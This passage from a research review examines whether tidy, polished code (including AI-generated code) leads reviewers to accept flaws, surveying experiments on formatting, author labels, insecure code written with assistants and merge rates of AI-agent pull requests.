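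The students had to report style faults as well as bugs, so those with untidy code had more to write down and perhaps less time to check the logic. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because students whose code had ten naming faults found as many bugs as those whose code had none, though they may not have noticed the bad names. Bugs found per unit of time did not differ significantly between the versions (p = 0.096).

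Walter et al. and Ryan et al. both cite Albayrak and Davenport's experiment as evidence that untidy code affects trust. The experiment did not measure trust, and its result suggests that polish has a benefit that trust ratings cannot measure.

In a later study, Fakhoury and others (2019) used eye tracking and a form of brain imaging to observe programmers who were locating bugs. *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (Casalnuovo, Lee and colleagues, 2019) reports that the study linked poor naming, but not poor structure, to higher mental load, and that both made performance worse. This suggests that names matter more for finding bugs than Albayrak and Davenport's result implies. But locating a known bug is a different task from reviewing code, because the programmer cannot stop early and declare the code correct.

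Some other experiments measured only understanding. *Evaluating Code Readability and Legibility* (2021), a review of studies with human readers, lists one entitled "Shorter Identifier Names Take Longer to Comprehend" and another that, according to its title, found that descriptive compound names improve comprehension. Reviewers ask for changes to spacing even though two experiments cited in *Understanding Code Understandability Improvements in Code Reviews* (2024), one by Santos and Gerosa and one by Sampaio and Barbosa, found no significant differences in how well people understood the code.

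Singh and others (2026) directly measured how often developers accepted incorrect code, but they varied the code's complexity rather than its polish. They asked 385 developers whether to accept a revision to some code. Developers accepted more incorrect revisions when complexity was greater, according to the summary in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026). A neatly formatted function can still be very complicated, so complexity is not the opposite of polish. But the result fits the idea that people miss more errors when code is hard to follow. If so, polish that makes code easier to follow should help them catch errors.

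### Why familiar code may be easier to accept

Casalnuovo and colleagues asked why programmers express a computation in the same few ways. A computer treats `i = i + 1` and `i = 1 + i` identically, but most programmers would write the first. The researchers argue that this is because programmers write for human readers as well as machines, and readers prefer familiar code.

To measure familiarity, the researchers trained a simple language model on about 118 million words and symbols of Java. The model estimates how probable each piece of code is, given the pieces before it. If a piece has probability p, its surprisal is −log₂ p bits, so each extra bit halves the probability. The researchers then rewrote code outside the training data without changing its meaning, by swapping the two sides of sums and comparisons, adding or removing unnecessary parentheses, and exchanging variable names. Most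 of these changes increased surprisal. Swapping the sides of a sum or product, for example, added about 0.75 bits, so the original was about 1.7 times as probable (2^0.75) as the swapped version.

In the second part of the research, 60 programmers from Mechanical Turk saw pairs of lines with the same meaning, such as these, and chose the one they preferred:

```java
outPacket = new byte[10 + length];
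outPacket = new byte[length + 10];
```

Participants chose the line to which the model assigned the higher probability 61.9% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The researchers had selected pairs with especially large differences in surprisal, so agreement on ordinary pairs may be lower. The majority preferred the more probable line in 80% of the pairs with swapped comparisons but in only half of the pairs with added parentheses. People tended to like the extra parentheses regardless of the model's prediction, perhaps because they make the order of operations obvious.

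These preferences concern correct code, and nobody in the experiment judged whether a line worked. Still, the reading research that Casalnuovo and colleagues draw on suggests why familiar code might be easier to accept. People find predictable wording easier to process. Experienced programmers also look for expected cues, called beacons, to infer what a passage does without working through every step. A reviewer who recognises a standard loop may therefore approve it without noticing that it uses `<=` instead of `<` and so runs once too often.

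AI coding models learn to produce probable code, so their mistakes may well look familiar, which could make them harder to notice. But an odd line could also stand out more when the code around it is familiar. We can't tell from the preference experiment which effect is larger.

The most direct evidence that polish can hide flaws comes from prose, not code. The workplace software company Atlassian asked 903 office workers to review a proposal for reducing IT support requests. The proposal deliberately lacked a plan for getting employees to use the new help site and measured success by web traffic instead of support requests. Atlassian randomly assigned reviewers to an unpolished version, an AI-polished version, or the polished version with an "Early Draft" label and a request for feedback. Compared with reviewers of the unpolished version, those who saw the unlabelled polished version were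 22% less likely to report the first flaw, 15% less likely to report the second, and 18% less willing to offer feedback. They were also 1.7 times as likely to think the author had put in high effort and 2.5 times as likely to see the draft as highly finalised. With the label, the share who saw it as highly finalised fell from 37% to 21%, and willingness to criticise returned to the level for the unpolished version. Polish made no meaningful difference to how often managers or people over 45 found the flaws. Reviewers spent 62% longer on the polished version and read it 31% more slowly, so they were not rushing. These figures imply that the polished version was also longer, and the AI had replaced plain words with business language, so the proposal may simply have been harder to read. A missing plan in a business proposal is also a different kind of flaw from a coding error such as a wrong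 operator. Atlassian's summary omits margins of error and the detection rates themselves.

### The missing experiment

The evidence suggests that programmers trust code with conventional formatting and naming somewhat more and are slightly more willing to reuse it, though the results for organisation suggest the opposite. The few results on defect detection in code suggest that tidiness helps reviewers or makes no difference. Tidiness could both increase trust and help reviewers find defects. Whether reviewers then accept more flawed code depends on which effect is larger, and none of these experiments measured both.

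No published experiment seems to have tested working reviewers on plain and polished versions of code with the same seeded flaws. Controlled experiments on code review usually vary something other than the code's appearance. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) lists experiments that turned the review tool into a game or showed reviewers earlier comments, and in its own experiment, some reviewers received an automatically generated review.

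The missing experiment would need correct functions as well as flawed ones. Different reviewers should see the two versions of each function, which would avoid the problem with the 18 Java classes. Reviewers should judge only whether the code works, so they don't lose time recording style faults, as Albayrak and Davenport's students did. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise in false acceptance from 50% to 60%, researchers would need nearly 400 judgements of flawed code for each version, and more if each reviewer judged several functions.

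## Experiments that change who is said to have written the code

Reviewers may recognise AI-generated code by its polish. If they also trust AI less than they trust people, the same polish that makes a function look correct could make them suspicious of it. A researcher who compared polished AI code with plainer human code would then be measuring the effect of the polish together with the effect of believing that a machine wrote the code. Researchers can isolate the effect of that belief by changing only the author label on the same code.

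These invented false acceptance rates show how the two effects could hide each other:

| | Label names a person | Label names an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain code | 30% | 20% |
| Polished code | 40% | 30% |

Polish raises false acceptance by 10 percentage points here, and the AI label lowers it by 10. Someone who compared plain code by people with polished code by AI would find 30% false acceptance in both groups and might conclude that neither polish nor authorship mattered. The same problem arises with real labels. Participants in Alarcon's 2020 study trusted Bill's repairs more than GenProg's, but the repairs also differed. Lower merge rates for AI-written changes could likewise reflect the code or the reputation of AI-written code.

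It isn't clear how often reviewers recognise AI work. In *The Perfection Paradox* (2026), 16 experts examined designs for an API, the set of operations one program offers to others, and only three correctly identified the AI-generated design. Those who got it wrong often cited its consistency as a sign of an experienced human designer, while those who were right used descriptions such as "too elegant". The test was small and used a design specification rather than code, but it suggests that polish can lead people to credit a skilled person as easily as to suspect a machine.

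### Patches labelled as machine-written

Some of the older evidence for a preference for human authors comes from Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020). *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking* analysed the decisions of 36 students who reviewed 60 small pull requests while lying in a brain scanner. Each pull request appeared for 25 seconds beside a photograph of a man, a photograph of a woman or a computer avatar, and the researchers attributed the same change to different authors for different participants.

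The students accepted 78.0% of the changes labelled as machine-written, 79.7% of those labelled as a man's and 84.4% of those labelled as a woman's. The differences among the three labels were statistically significant but small, and they came more from the high rate for women than from a low rate for machines. The gap of 1.7 points between the machine and the man could easily be due to chance, according to a rough calculation that treats the decisions as independent.

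In *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020) gave ten students up to ten minutes to review each of six patches to a Java charting library. They randomly credited half the patches to a repair tool called jGenProg and half to an invented programmer called David Gilbert. The students accepted 60% of the patches with the machine label and 52% of those with the human label, whereas Huang and colleagues found a difference in the other direction. With only 60 reviews, the margin of error on that 8-point difference is about 25 points either way, so the experiment is very weak evidence about how the label affects acceptance. Accuracy and time per patch were similar under the two labels.

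The students' opinions and eye movements did differ with the label. They rated patches labelled human-written higher for readability and style, but those labelled machine-written higher for overall quality, and they said they would rather give a critical task to the machine. They looked more at the patched code when they thought a person had written it, and more at the tests when they thought a machine had.

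The readability result suggests that readability ratings partly reflect what reviewers think of the code's author, because the code was the same under both labels. Researchers who use such ratings to confirm that one version is more polished than another should therefore keep the author label fixed.

### Seniority and AI disclosure at Microsoft

In *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) ran a far larger experiment, in which 447 Microsoft engineers each reviewed the same four code changes, for a total of 1,788 reviews. Each change came from a fictional author with the title "Level 1 Engineer" or "Principal Engineer". The commit message, the author's short description of the change, ended with a sentence stating whether AI had assisted with the code. The researchers matched changes to authors at random for each participant.

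One change had four seeded bugs, two had two each, and the last, an AI-generated fix to a tic-tac-toe program, had none. One of the flawed functions adds two numbers digit by digit but fails to carry a one when a column adds up to exactly 10.

After each review, participants rated the code's quality, readability and security, and the researchers combined these ratings into one score. Participants also rated the author's competence and laziness, and said whether they would recommend the author for a job. The researchers counted each participant's comments on the code.

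Author seniority biased the reviews. The senior title raised the score for the code by 0.148 (p = 0.001) and the score for the author's competence by 0.178 (p < 0.001), both roughly in standard deviations. Participants also rated identical code as less readable and less secure when its author was said to be junior. AI disclosure had no detectable effect on any outcome, and its estimated effect on the competence score was −0.034 (95% interval from −0.130 to 0.061).

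"Biased the reviews" here means that the ratings changed. Seniority affected neither the number of comments nor the job recommendation, and participants never had to approve or reject anything. The researchers counted comments rather than bugs found, so the seeded bugs can't be used to calculate a false acceptance rate or to measure how well participants told buggy code from correct code.

The researchers also changed the rule on comments partway through. Comments were optional at first, but some participants left none even on code with bugs, so later participants had to leave at least one. The new rule applied to 804 reviews, or 45% of the total. The change can't account for the seniority effect, because each participant saw both titles under a single rule, and the researchers also adjusted for it. But it makes the comment count a poorer measure of scrutiny, since a single comment from a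 later participant may only show that they followed the instructions.

The null result for AI depends on participants having read the disclosure, which the researchers did not check directly. In optional written feedback, participants mentioned AI in 28 of 238 responses about code with the disclosure and in 7 of 236 about code without it. Some clearly noticed the disclosure, but others may have missed it, which would have weakened the measured effect.

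Butler and colleagues asked participants for the author's level, and only 48% of the answers matched the job title shown on the page. The answers correlated much more strongly with participants' own ratings of the code (0.41) than with the title (0.09). Many participants apparently took the question as asking how senior the author seemed. If reviewers infer seniority from code, polish could raise their ratings by making the code look like the work of someone experienced. Some of the API experts explained the AI's consistency in this way. No experiment has tested whether polish raises ratings by making the author seem more senior.

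An earlier test of seniority found no such effect. Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *An Eye for Trust*, had 37 students review six patches attributed to either a "Senior Developer" at $100 an hour or a "Developer" at $40. The students accepted 54% of the senior developer's patches and 57% of the junior's, and their decisions were right 68% and 65% of the time, respectively. The paper seems to report an experiment that the team first published in 2024, and a few stray passages describe a different study, about GitHub Copilot, so its details need some caution.

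Butler and colleagues suggest that students care less about rank because they have spent little time in a workplace hierarchy. They may be right, but the small number of reviews could explain the disagreement by itself. With 222 reviews, an effect on code ratings as small as the one at Microsoft would reach statistical significance only about a fifth of the time.

### Where reviewers spend their time

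Yabesi and colleagues also labelled each patch as high or low priority. The students spent an average of 449 seconds on high-priority patches and 406 on the others (p = 0.04), looked more at the tests, and rated the high-priority patches higher for quality. They accepted 56% of the high-priority patches and 50% of the others, which was not a significant difference. About two-thirds of the students said that priority had no influence on their decision. A label can evidently change how people read and rate code without detectably changing whether they accept it, though a sample of this size could have missed a moderate effect on acceptance.

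Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, found something similar when they told practitioners that an AI model had written parts of the code. Their 32 participants, from 20 organisations, reviewed four Python files adapted from open-source projects, all written by people before ChatGPT or Copilot was available. The researchers added faults in logic and code quality, then labelled some passages as the output of a fictional tool called CodeForgeAI. Each of these passages had the label for some participants but not for others.

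Participants looked at labelled passages for longer, by about 5 seconds (a third) for one six-line passage and about 15 seconds (60%) for a more complex 25-line passage. The difference was negligible for very short passages. The length of their saccades, the jumps the eye makes between resting points, did not change. Khojah and colleagues treat short saccades as a sign of thorough reading, so they conclude that reviewers spent more time on the labelled code without reading it more thoroughly. Saccade length is a fairly indirect measure of thoroughness. The researchers did not score how many of the faults participants found, so it is unknown whether the extra time helped.

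Some of that time may have been due to how the code was presented rather than to distrust of AI. The label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and the editor highlighted the whole passage. Fourteen participants used the prompt in their review, as a requirement to check the code against or as documentation. A plain "written by AI" notice might have had a smaller effect.

In interviews, 20 of the 32 said they had judged all the code by the same criteria. The other 12 had changed what they looked for, in a direction that depended on how far they trusted AI:

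| Trust in AI | Faults they expected from AI | What they checked |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Poor quality or inconsistent style | Readability, conventions, fit with the rest of the code |
| Lower | Errors in logic | Whether the code does what it should |

AI-generated code usually has few faults in readability or style, so a trusting reviewer who looks mainly for such faults could approve it without checking the logic. This is only a possibility, because Khojah and colleagues found no consistent gaze pattern distinguishing the 12 from the rest and did not compare the faults each group caught.

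There is some evidence that disclosure can help. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Developer Behaviors in Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, had 28 developers check and fix code that Copilot had produced, and told only half of them where it came from. According to the summary in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, those who knew put more effort into some kinds of checking and performed better on some measures. However, the task was to repair the code, so the developers could not simply approve it.

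### What a null label effect leaves open

The experiments that swap author labels on identical code all hold its polish constant. They compare the columns of the invented table but not its rows. Reviewers could ignore the label completely and still accept flawed code more often when it is tidy. The Microsoft result is therefore compatible with a large effect of polish, a small one or none.

In the experiment by Singh and others, more complex code led developers to accept more incorrect revisions. The experiment also varied whether the label named a human or an AI, and *Plausible Is Not Enough* reports that this had no statistically supported effect. This is stronger evidence about labels than the Microsoft ratings, because developers had to decide whether to accept revisions, some of which were incorrect. But it also doesn't show how developers would have judged a more polished version of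 the same revision.

The effect of polish may also depend on the label. A game developer in Khojah and colleagues' study said that strangely complex code from a person probably had a reason behind it, whereas the same code from an AI just looked strange. Reviewers might similarly give credit for tidy code only when they think a person wrote it. To find out, researchers would have to test all four cells of the table in a single experiment, with both correct and flawed code in each.

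### Familiarity with AI

An experiment reported before the one at Microsoft did find a penalty for using AI. *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) reports that reviewers of identical code rated an engineer's competence 9% lower when they believed the engineer had used AI. The experiment had more than 1,000 reviewers, according to LeadDev's *Are you paying the AI competence penalty?* (2025). The 95% interval at Microsoft excludes a 9% penalty, so the difference between the two results is unlikely to be due to chance.

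Butler and colleagues think familiarity is the main explanation. In the earlier experiment, at a large Chinese technology company, only 41% of reviewers had adopted AI. The penalty was 0.46 standard deviations among those who had not and 0.02 among those who had. At Microsoft, 97.8% of participants used AI to generate code at least occasionally. If reviewers stop penalising AI once they use it, that would explain both results and some of the distrust of machines in 2020, when few programmers had worked with a repair tool.

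However, nobody assigned engineers to adopt AI, and those who chose to may have had a higher opinion of it from the start. The label's meaning has also changed. In 2020 it referred to a tool that wrote a patch by itself, while the Microsoft disclosure named a person who had used AI as an aid and was still responsible for the code. Schilke and Reimann, whose 13 experiments Butler and colleagues discuss, found that disclosing AI use reduced trust even among people who viewed technology favourably, though the reduction was smaller.

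Programmers still say they treat AI code differently. In the survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), respondents rated how willing they would be to accept a revision without further explanation once it had passed automated checks. For refactoring, which reorganises code without changing its behaviour, 146 were less willing to accept the AI-generated revision than the human one, and 21 were more willing. The paper treats such gaps as upper bounds, because the question about AI always came second and specifically mentioned additional human explanation.

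Familiarity may plausibly explain the Microsoft result, but the experiment could not test this because only about ten participants never used AI to write code, too few to compare with the rest.

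## Studies of people judging wrong or insecure model output

AI models produce polish and errors in the same output, and most studies of how people handle real output don't vary either one. These studies measure how often people accept wrong answers or insecure code, but not how much polish contributes, because no comparison group saw the same errors in a plainer form. People could also accept those errors because the task is difficult, they lack time, or they generally trust automation.

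### Wrong answers to programming questions

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT 517 Stack Overflow questions and checked its answers against accepted human answers and other sources. They found errors in 52% of ChatGPT's answers and unnecessary material in 77%. The answers came from GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version in 2023, so the error rate is not a guide to current models. More than half of the wrong answers came from misunderstanding the question, while only 28% had errors in their code.

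Twelve programmers, eleven of them students, then judged answers to a selection of eight questions. For each question they saw ChatGPT's answer and the human one, in random order and with the same fonts and code format. They rated both and chose the one they preferred. They could run code and search the web, but could not look up the question on Stack Overflow or enter it into ChatGPT. They preferred ChatGPT's answer in 34.82% of the 56 comparisons, and 77.27% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred contained misinformation. They failed to recognise incorrect answers 39.34% of the time.

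Of the ChatGPT answers that participants preferred, 77.27% were wrong, but about 63% would have been wrong even if correctness had no effect on preference, because ChatGPT got five of the eight questions wrong. Participants preferred ChatGPT's answer only about 20 times, so chance could explain the difference. Overall, they preferred the human answers and rated them as more correct, at 4.41 against 3.21 out of 5. Kabir and colleagues don't report how often participants rejected correct answers, so we can't tell whether participants missed errors because they accepted answers too readily or because they were bad at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

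Participants cited polish when the researchers asked why they had missed an error. Seven of the twelve mentioned ChatGPT's logical, insightful explanations and its comprehensive, readable solutions. Four said they preferred its well-structured, polite language, though two preferred the casual style of the human answers. But people often don't know what swayed them, and an explanation needs more than good wording to seem logical. Six participants blamed their own lack of expertise. The researchers found no significant link between expertise in the topic and missed errors, but twelve people are too few to rule one out.

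Participants also had only 20 minutes and got through about five questions on average, which left roughly four minutes per question to read, check and rate two answers. They often missed errors when checking meant running code or reading long documentation. Time pressure and task difficulty explain these misses at least as well as polish does. General trust in AI is a weaker explanation, since participants correctly identified ChatGPT's answer about 81% of the time and usually preferred the other one.

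### Choosing the better of two programs

In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), programmers with more time did fairly well at spotting wrong code. Eighteen software developers compared pairs of Python programs for correctness, efficiency or security. The ground truth came from thorough tests, a count of processor instructions and a security scanner, respectively. Three developers judged each pair, and the researchers took the majority verdict.

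In this table, each pair on which the developers did not choose a winner adds half a point to the accuracy score. The three columns before the accuracy column can be calculated from the published scores and share of undecided pairs.

| Property | Pairs | Right choice | No choice | Wrong choice | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 660 | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% | 84.9% |
| Efficiency | 352 | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% | 74.9% |
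| Security | 207 | 22.7% | 73.9% | 3.3% | 59.7% |

When the developers named one program as more secure, they were right about 87% of the time. Their low score on security comes from the 74% of pairs they judged equally secure, even though the scanner had found a vulnerability in only one of the programs. A reviewer who can't see that difference would presumably approve the insecure program as readily as the secure one.

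In signal detection theory, d′ for a choice between two items is √2 × z(share correct). If we treat the undecided pairs as guesses, d′ is about 1.46 for correctness, 0.95 for efficiency and 0.35 for security. The 1.46 is more than twice the 0.62 for Kaufman and Murali's participants, but it is based on the combined verdict of three people on different material. A single developer would probably have scored lower.

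Polish is an unlikely explanation for the security result. The researchers had GPT-4o repair each vulnerable program to produce the secure one, so the two probably looked much alike, and they removed the comments from both. Specialist knowledge seems to matter more. In one pair, the programs looked up a running process in roughly these two ways:

```python
os.popen("ps -p " + pid).read()
subprocess.run(["ps", "-p", pid], capture_output=True)
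```

All three developers preferred the first line, which passes the whole text to the system's command shell, so anyone who controls `pid` can add their own command, much as in the SQL injection example. The second line runs only the program `ps`.

Other mistakes could have been avoided without specialist knowledge. One task involved counting the lower-case letters with odd character codes. All three developers overlooked the word "lower-case", but every AI model in the comparison took it into account. None of the developers reported low confidence on any of the three properties.

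Each judgement took 7.8 minutes on average, and each pair took 23.4 person-minutes, which cost about $6.10 at California's minimum wage. Developers spent longer on security and efficiency (about 9 minutes) than on correctness (6.8), so haste probably doesn't explain the weak security score. They could test programs for correctness, and some said this made those pairs easier to judge.

In the correctness pairs, an AI model had written the wrong program and a person had written the right one. Developers usually chose the human program, so if the style of AI code made it look more correct, the effect was too weak to reverse that preference. This result applies only to code without comments or an accompanying explanation. Errors are also easier to see when comparing two programs than when reviewing a single pull request.

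### Insecure code written with an assistant

In most of the security studies, people write code with an assistant instead of judging finished code. The share of insecure solutions therefore depends on both how often the assistant suggests insecure code and how often people accept it, so it is not a false acceptance rate.

For the often-cited *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues recruited 47 people, mostly students. They gave 33 of them an assistant built on Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, and the other 14 worked without one. Everyone could search the web and knew that the tasks concerned security. The researchers dropped one of the six tasks because its wording was too vague. The table shows the share of participants who wrote a secure solution to each of the other five.

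| Task | Language | With assistant | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | Python | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | Python | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | Python | 12% | 29% |
| Add a row to a database | JavaScript | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number with commas | C | 21% | 14% |

The unassisted group did better on four of the five tasks, but the evidence is weaker than Perry and colleagues suggest when they describe the assisted group's code as significantly less secure. In the analysis that pools the tasks and adjusts for experience, the odds of a secure solution were about half as high with the assistant (odds ratio 0.53, 95% interval 0.28 to 1.02, p = 0.056). In the same analysis of each task separately, no effect of the assistant remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

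For the database result, the text reports SQL injection vulnerabilities in 36% of the assisted solutions and 7% of the unassisted ones (p = 0.041), but the accompanying table lists 21% of the unassisted solutions as vulnerable. If 21% is right, the difference is not significant.

The recordings suggest one way that flaws got through. One participant took the assistant's code for signing a message, added a missing import, wrote some tests, and submitted the code when it passed. Like the SQL injection example, the code worked but was insecure. The participant had tested it, so polish alone doesn't explain the mistake.

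Other researchers found smaller effects or none. Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, had 58 students write functions for a shopping list in C, with or without a Codex-based assistant. The assisted group produced critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10% above the control group's. Accepted suggestions accounted for 36% of the assisted group's bugs, and the students wrote most of the rest themselves. They had two weeks, whereas Perry's participants had two hours, so time pressure may account for some of the difference. The programming language may matter too, because Perry and colleagues also found no clear harm on their one task in C.

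In the largest of these experiments, neither the free nor the paid version of Google's Gemini made a significant difference to the security of developers' code, while programming experience improved it. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) analysed code from 159 developers, most of them freelancers. Each had two days to build part of a web application with the free version, the paid version or no AI. The researchers checked the code for five kinds of vulnerability, including SQL injection. They chose the sample size to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a small one. They also excluded 30 people after assigning them to groups, mostly for using the wrong tools, which could have made the groups less comparable.

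In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) had 44 professional developers do one Java task with GitHub Copilot, running GPT-4o, and another without it. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server, and the other was to obtain a user's permission to read their Gmail inbox. Copilot raised the share of working solutions to the Gmail task from 45% to 91%. No solution was fully secure, with or without Copilot, even though the developers knew that the researchers would assess security.

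"Fully secure" was a strict standard, since a single omission was enough to fail. But the counts of individual faults also barely differed between developers with and without Copilot. In the connection task, 18 developers with Copilot and 19 without it used outdated encryption or left the version unspecified, and none of the 44 checked that the server's name matched its certificate. Polish doesn't explain these omissions well, because developers who wrote the code themselves made them too. The difficulty of the task is the simpler explanation. A missing check is also hard to notice in both tidy and untidy code, because nothing on the screen looks wrong.

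Under some conditions, AI assistance is associated with better security. Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can’t make it any worse*, asked 80 freelancers to write the part of a website that stores new users' passwords. Participants told both to use AI and to store the passwords securely scored higher on security than those who did not use AI. Mousavi and colleagues summarise an experiment by Asare and others, which found that Copilot improved security on a complex task but had no significant effect on a simpler one.

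These results don't show that developers have become better judges. If newer assistants suggest secure code more often, a developer who accepts every suggestion will submit safer code without judging it any better. Assistants also still suggest insecure code. *SWE-chat* (2026), which uses records of real sessions with coding agents, reports that commits written almost entirely by the agent introduced vulnerabilities at about 3.8 times the rate of human-only commits, according to an automatic scanner. The commits were not matched for difficulty or purpose, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using an agent.

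### Confidence in insecure code

On every task in Perry and colleagues' experiment, participants with the assistant rated their solutions as more secure, on average, than the control group did. The gap remained among participants whose solutions were insecure. On the encryption task, those with the assistant rated the security of their insecure solutions at 3.5 out of 5 on average, and those without it at 2.0. The 2.0 average is very uncertain because only about two people in the control group wrote an insecure solution to that task.

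Participants who wrote insecure code trusted the assistant more than those who wrote secure code, with average ratings of 4.0 and 1.5 on the file task. Trust may have led people to accept bad suggestions, but people who knew more about security may also have both distrusted the assistant and written better code. The participants' comments support more than one explanation. One person, who was very weak at JavaScript, trusted the machine to know more. Another trusted it because "it used library functions", which is a reaction to the code but not to its polish, since the choice of library can change what the code does.

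Mousavi and colleagues' results suggest that such overconfidence doesn't depend on AI. After each task, the developers said whether they believed they had solved it securely. These are the shares who agreed, although every solution had at least one security fault:

| Task | With Copilot | Without Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted connection | 64% | 77% |
| Gmail permission | 77% | 64% |

Copilot had no significant effect on these beliefs, and the differences were in opposite directions on the two tasks. Most developers who wrote the code without AI were also wrong about its security. Researchers who measure confidence only in people using an assistant could easily attribute this ordinary overconfidence to the assistant's output.

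### Accepting insecure suggestions

Researchers can remove one source of uncertainty by controlling what the assistant suggests. In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior*, Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) studied 76 freelance developers who had to store passwords. In three of the four conditions, an imitation of ChatGPT suggested protecting the passwords with MD5, an old method of scrambling data that is no longer safe for this purpose. Of the developers who received a notice that the AI's recommendation was insecure, 32% still accepted a weak suggestion, mistakenly considering it secure and often feeling confident in their choice.

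The MD5 suggestion works like a seeded flaw, so the 32% is much closer to a false acceptance rate than the vulnerability rates are. Unless these developers overlooked the warning, failing to notice the problem can't fully explain why they accepted the suggestion. They may have trusted the assistant more than the warning, or not known enough about password storage to see why it mattered. The experiment doesn't show whether fewer of them would have accepted a plainer version of the same suggestion.

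People's general trust in a tool doesn't always predict whether they accept its code. Many of Yardim and colleagues' participants copied AI-generated code while worrying that it might be outdated or vulnerable. Oh and others tested assistants that an attacker had manipulated to suggest insecure code. According to Jost and colleagues, participants in that study trusted code completion tools more than code generation tools, but Yardim and colleagues report that developers were more likely to include insecure code when they used a generation tool. This result could reflect polish, because a tool that writes a whole passage may make it look finished, or effort, because the developer has more to check.

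Developers have also missed flaws in the output of a more recent model. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional engineers and watched 14 of them work with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. Only two of the 14 caught security problems that the task description had not mentioned. One saw that a function for updating user profiles never checked whose profile it was changing, so any user could edit anyone else's. The other asked the AI whether any security concerns remained and learned of a risk he had not considered.

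Before the sessions, one interviewee warned that "code can look correct but still be insecure". This fairly describes the worry about polish, but the sessions don't test it, because they didn't compare the AI's code with plainer code or with code that the engineers wrote themselves. The task descriptions deliberately left out security requirements, and the one for the profile function specified that each request should contain a user's ID. Engineers who accepted the AI's code may have thought that it did what the task required.

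The interviews suggest that effort and circumstances mattered as well as appearance. One engineer said that AI tools made him lazy and that he no longer read code line by line. Another was satisfied with the AI's code during the session but said he would not have been in his actual job. The low detection rate may therefore overstate how much such engineers miss at work. However, they had all just spent part of the session discussing security, which should have made them more alert to it.

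## Pull request records and reviewers' own accounts

Reviewers may behave differently at work than in a study, and pull requests record what they do at work. On GitHub, which hosts most open-source projects, researchers can see whether someone merged a change or closed it unmerged, how long the decision took, how many comments people left and how long the description was. The records do not show whether a merged change was flawed, or whether anyone read it. A reviewer who read a change closely and found nothing to criticise can leave the same record as one who only glanced at the description.

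A merge rate therefore mixes the two rates that matter here. If q is the share of submitted changes that are correct, the merge rate is

M = qH + (1 − q)F

where H and F are again the shares of correct and flawed changes that reviewers approve. M can rise because authors submit better code or because reviewers let more through. It also responds weakly to F when most changes are correct. Suppose that 20% of changes are flawed, and that polish raises F from 30% to 40% and leaves H alone. M then rises by only 2 percentage points. Starting from a merge rate of 60%, researchers would need more than 9,000 pull requests in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that rise.

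Most of these studies also measure only one part of surface polish, the description that accompanies the change. Few measure the formatting, names or comments in the code itself.

### Merge rates for AI-written changes

Coding agents are AI systems that write code changes and open pull requests with little supervision. Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, collected 567 pull requests that carried a notice from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, and matched them with 567 that the same people had submitted to the same 157 projects without it. Maintainers merged 83.8% of the AI changes and 91.0% of the human ones. The median description was 355 words for the AI changes and 56 for the human ones.

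The AI changes had much longer explanations and did slightly worse, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of polish. The AI changes also added twice as many lines (a median of 48 against 24) and more often combined several purposes (39.9% against 12.2%). People did find problems in the AI code. About 45% of the merged AI changes needed further commits before merging, and 47.7% of those revisions included bug fixes. The records don't show how many bugs everyone missed.

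The gap was wider for security work. Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, identified 1,293 security changes by five agents, of which maintainers had decided 1,130. They merged 61.5% of these, against 77.3% of the agents' other changes and 79.2% of 634 human security changes from some of the same repositories. The researchers then split the AI changes by the length of the description:

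| Description | Security changes | Merged | Other changes | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 36 words | 125 | 86.4% | 10,175 | 84.6% |
| 36 to 69 words | 153 | 86.3% | 11,220 | 84.1% |
| Over 69 words | 852 | 53.4% | 8,759 | 60.2% |

Most of the difference in merge rate between security changes and the agents' other changes comes from the length of their descriptions. If maintainers had merged security changes at the same rate as other changes with descriptions of similar length, they would have merged about 66% of them, which accounts for 11 of the 16 percentage points.

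Reviewers' apparent dislike of long explanations in the table may reflect the size of the change rather than polish. Siddiq and colleagues use description length as a stand-in for size, and reviewers may well be more cautious about large changes. Length also depends heavily on the agent. Security changes by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had a median description length of 42 words, and maintainers merged 86.6% of them. For GitHub Copilot, the figures were 336 words and 49.6%.

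A lower merge rate also does not mean that reviewers found more flaws. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read the comments, test results and later commits for 353 rejected AI changes. Only 35.7% of the rejections showed an observable failure by the agent, such as a failing test or a reviewer's comment that the change did not work. Another 31.2% were related to workflow, such as a duplicate change or a discussion that went quiet. The remaining 33.1% had no visible reason. Observable failures appeared in 48% of Codex's rejections but only 24% of those for Devin, an agent that works largely on its own.

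Merges are just as hard to interpret. Of 364 merged changes, 79.1% had no revision following feedback and no commit by the reviewer. The code may have been good, the reviewer may have trusted it because it looked good, or nobody may have read it.

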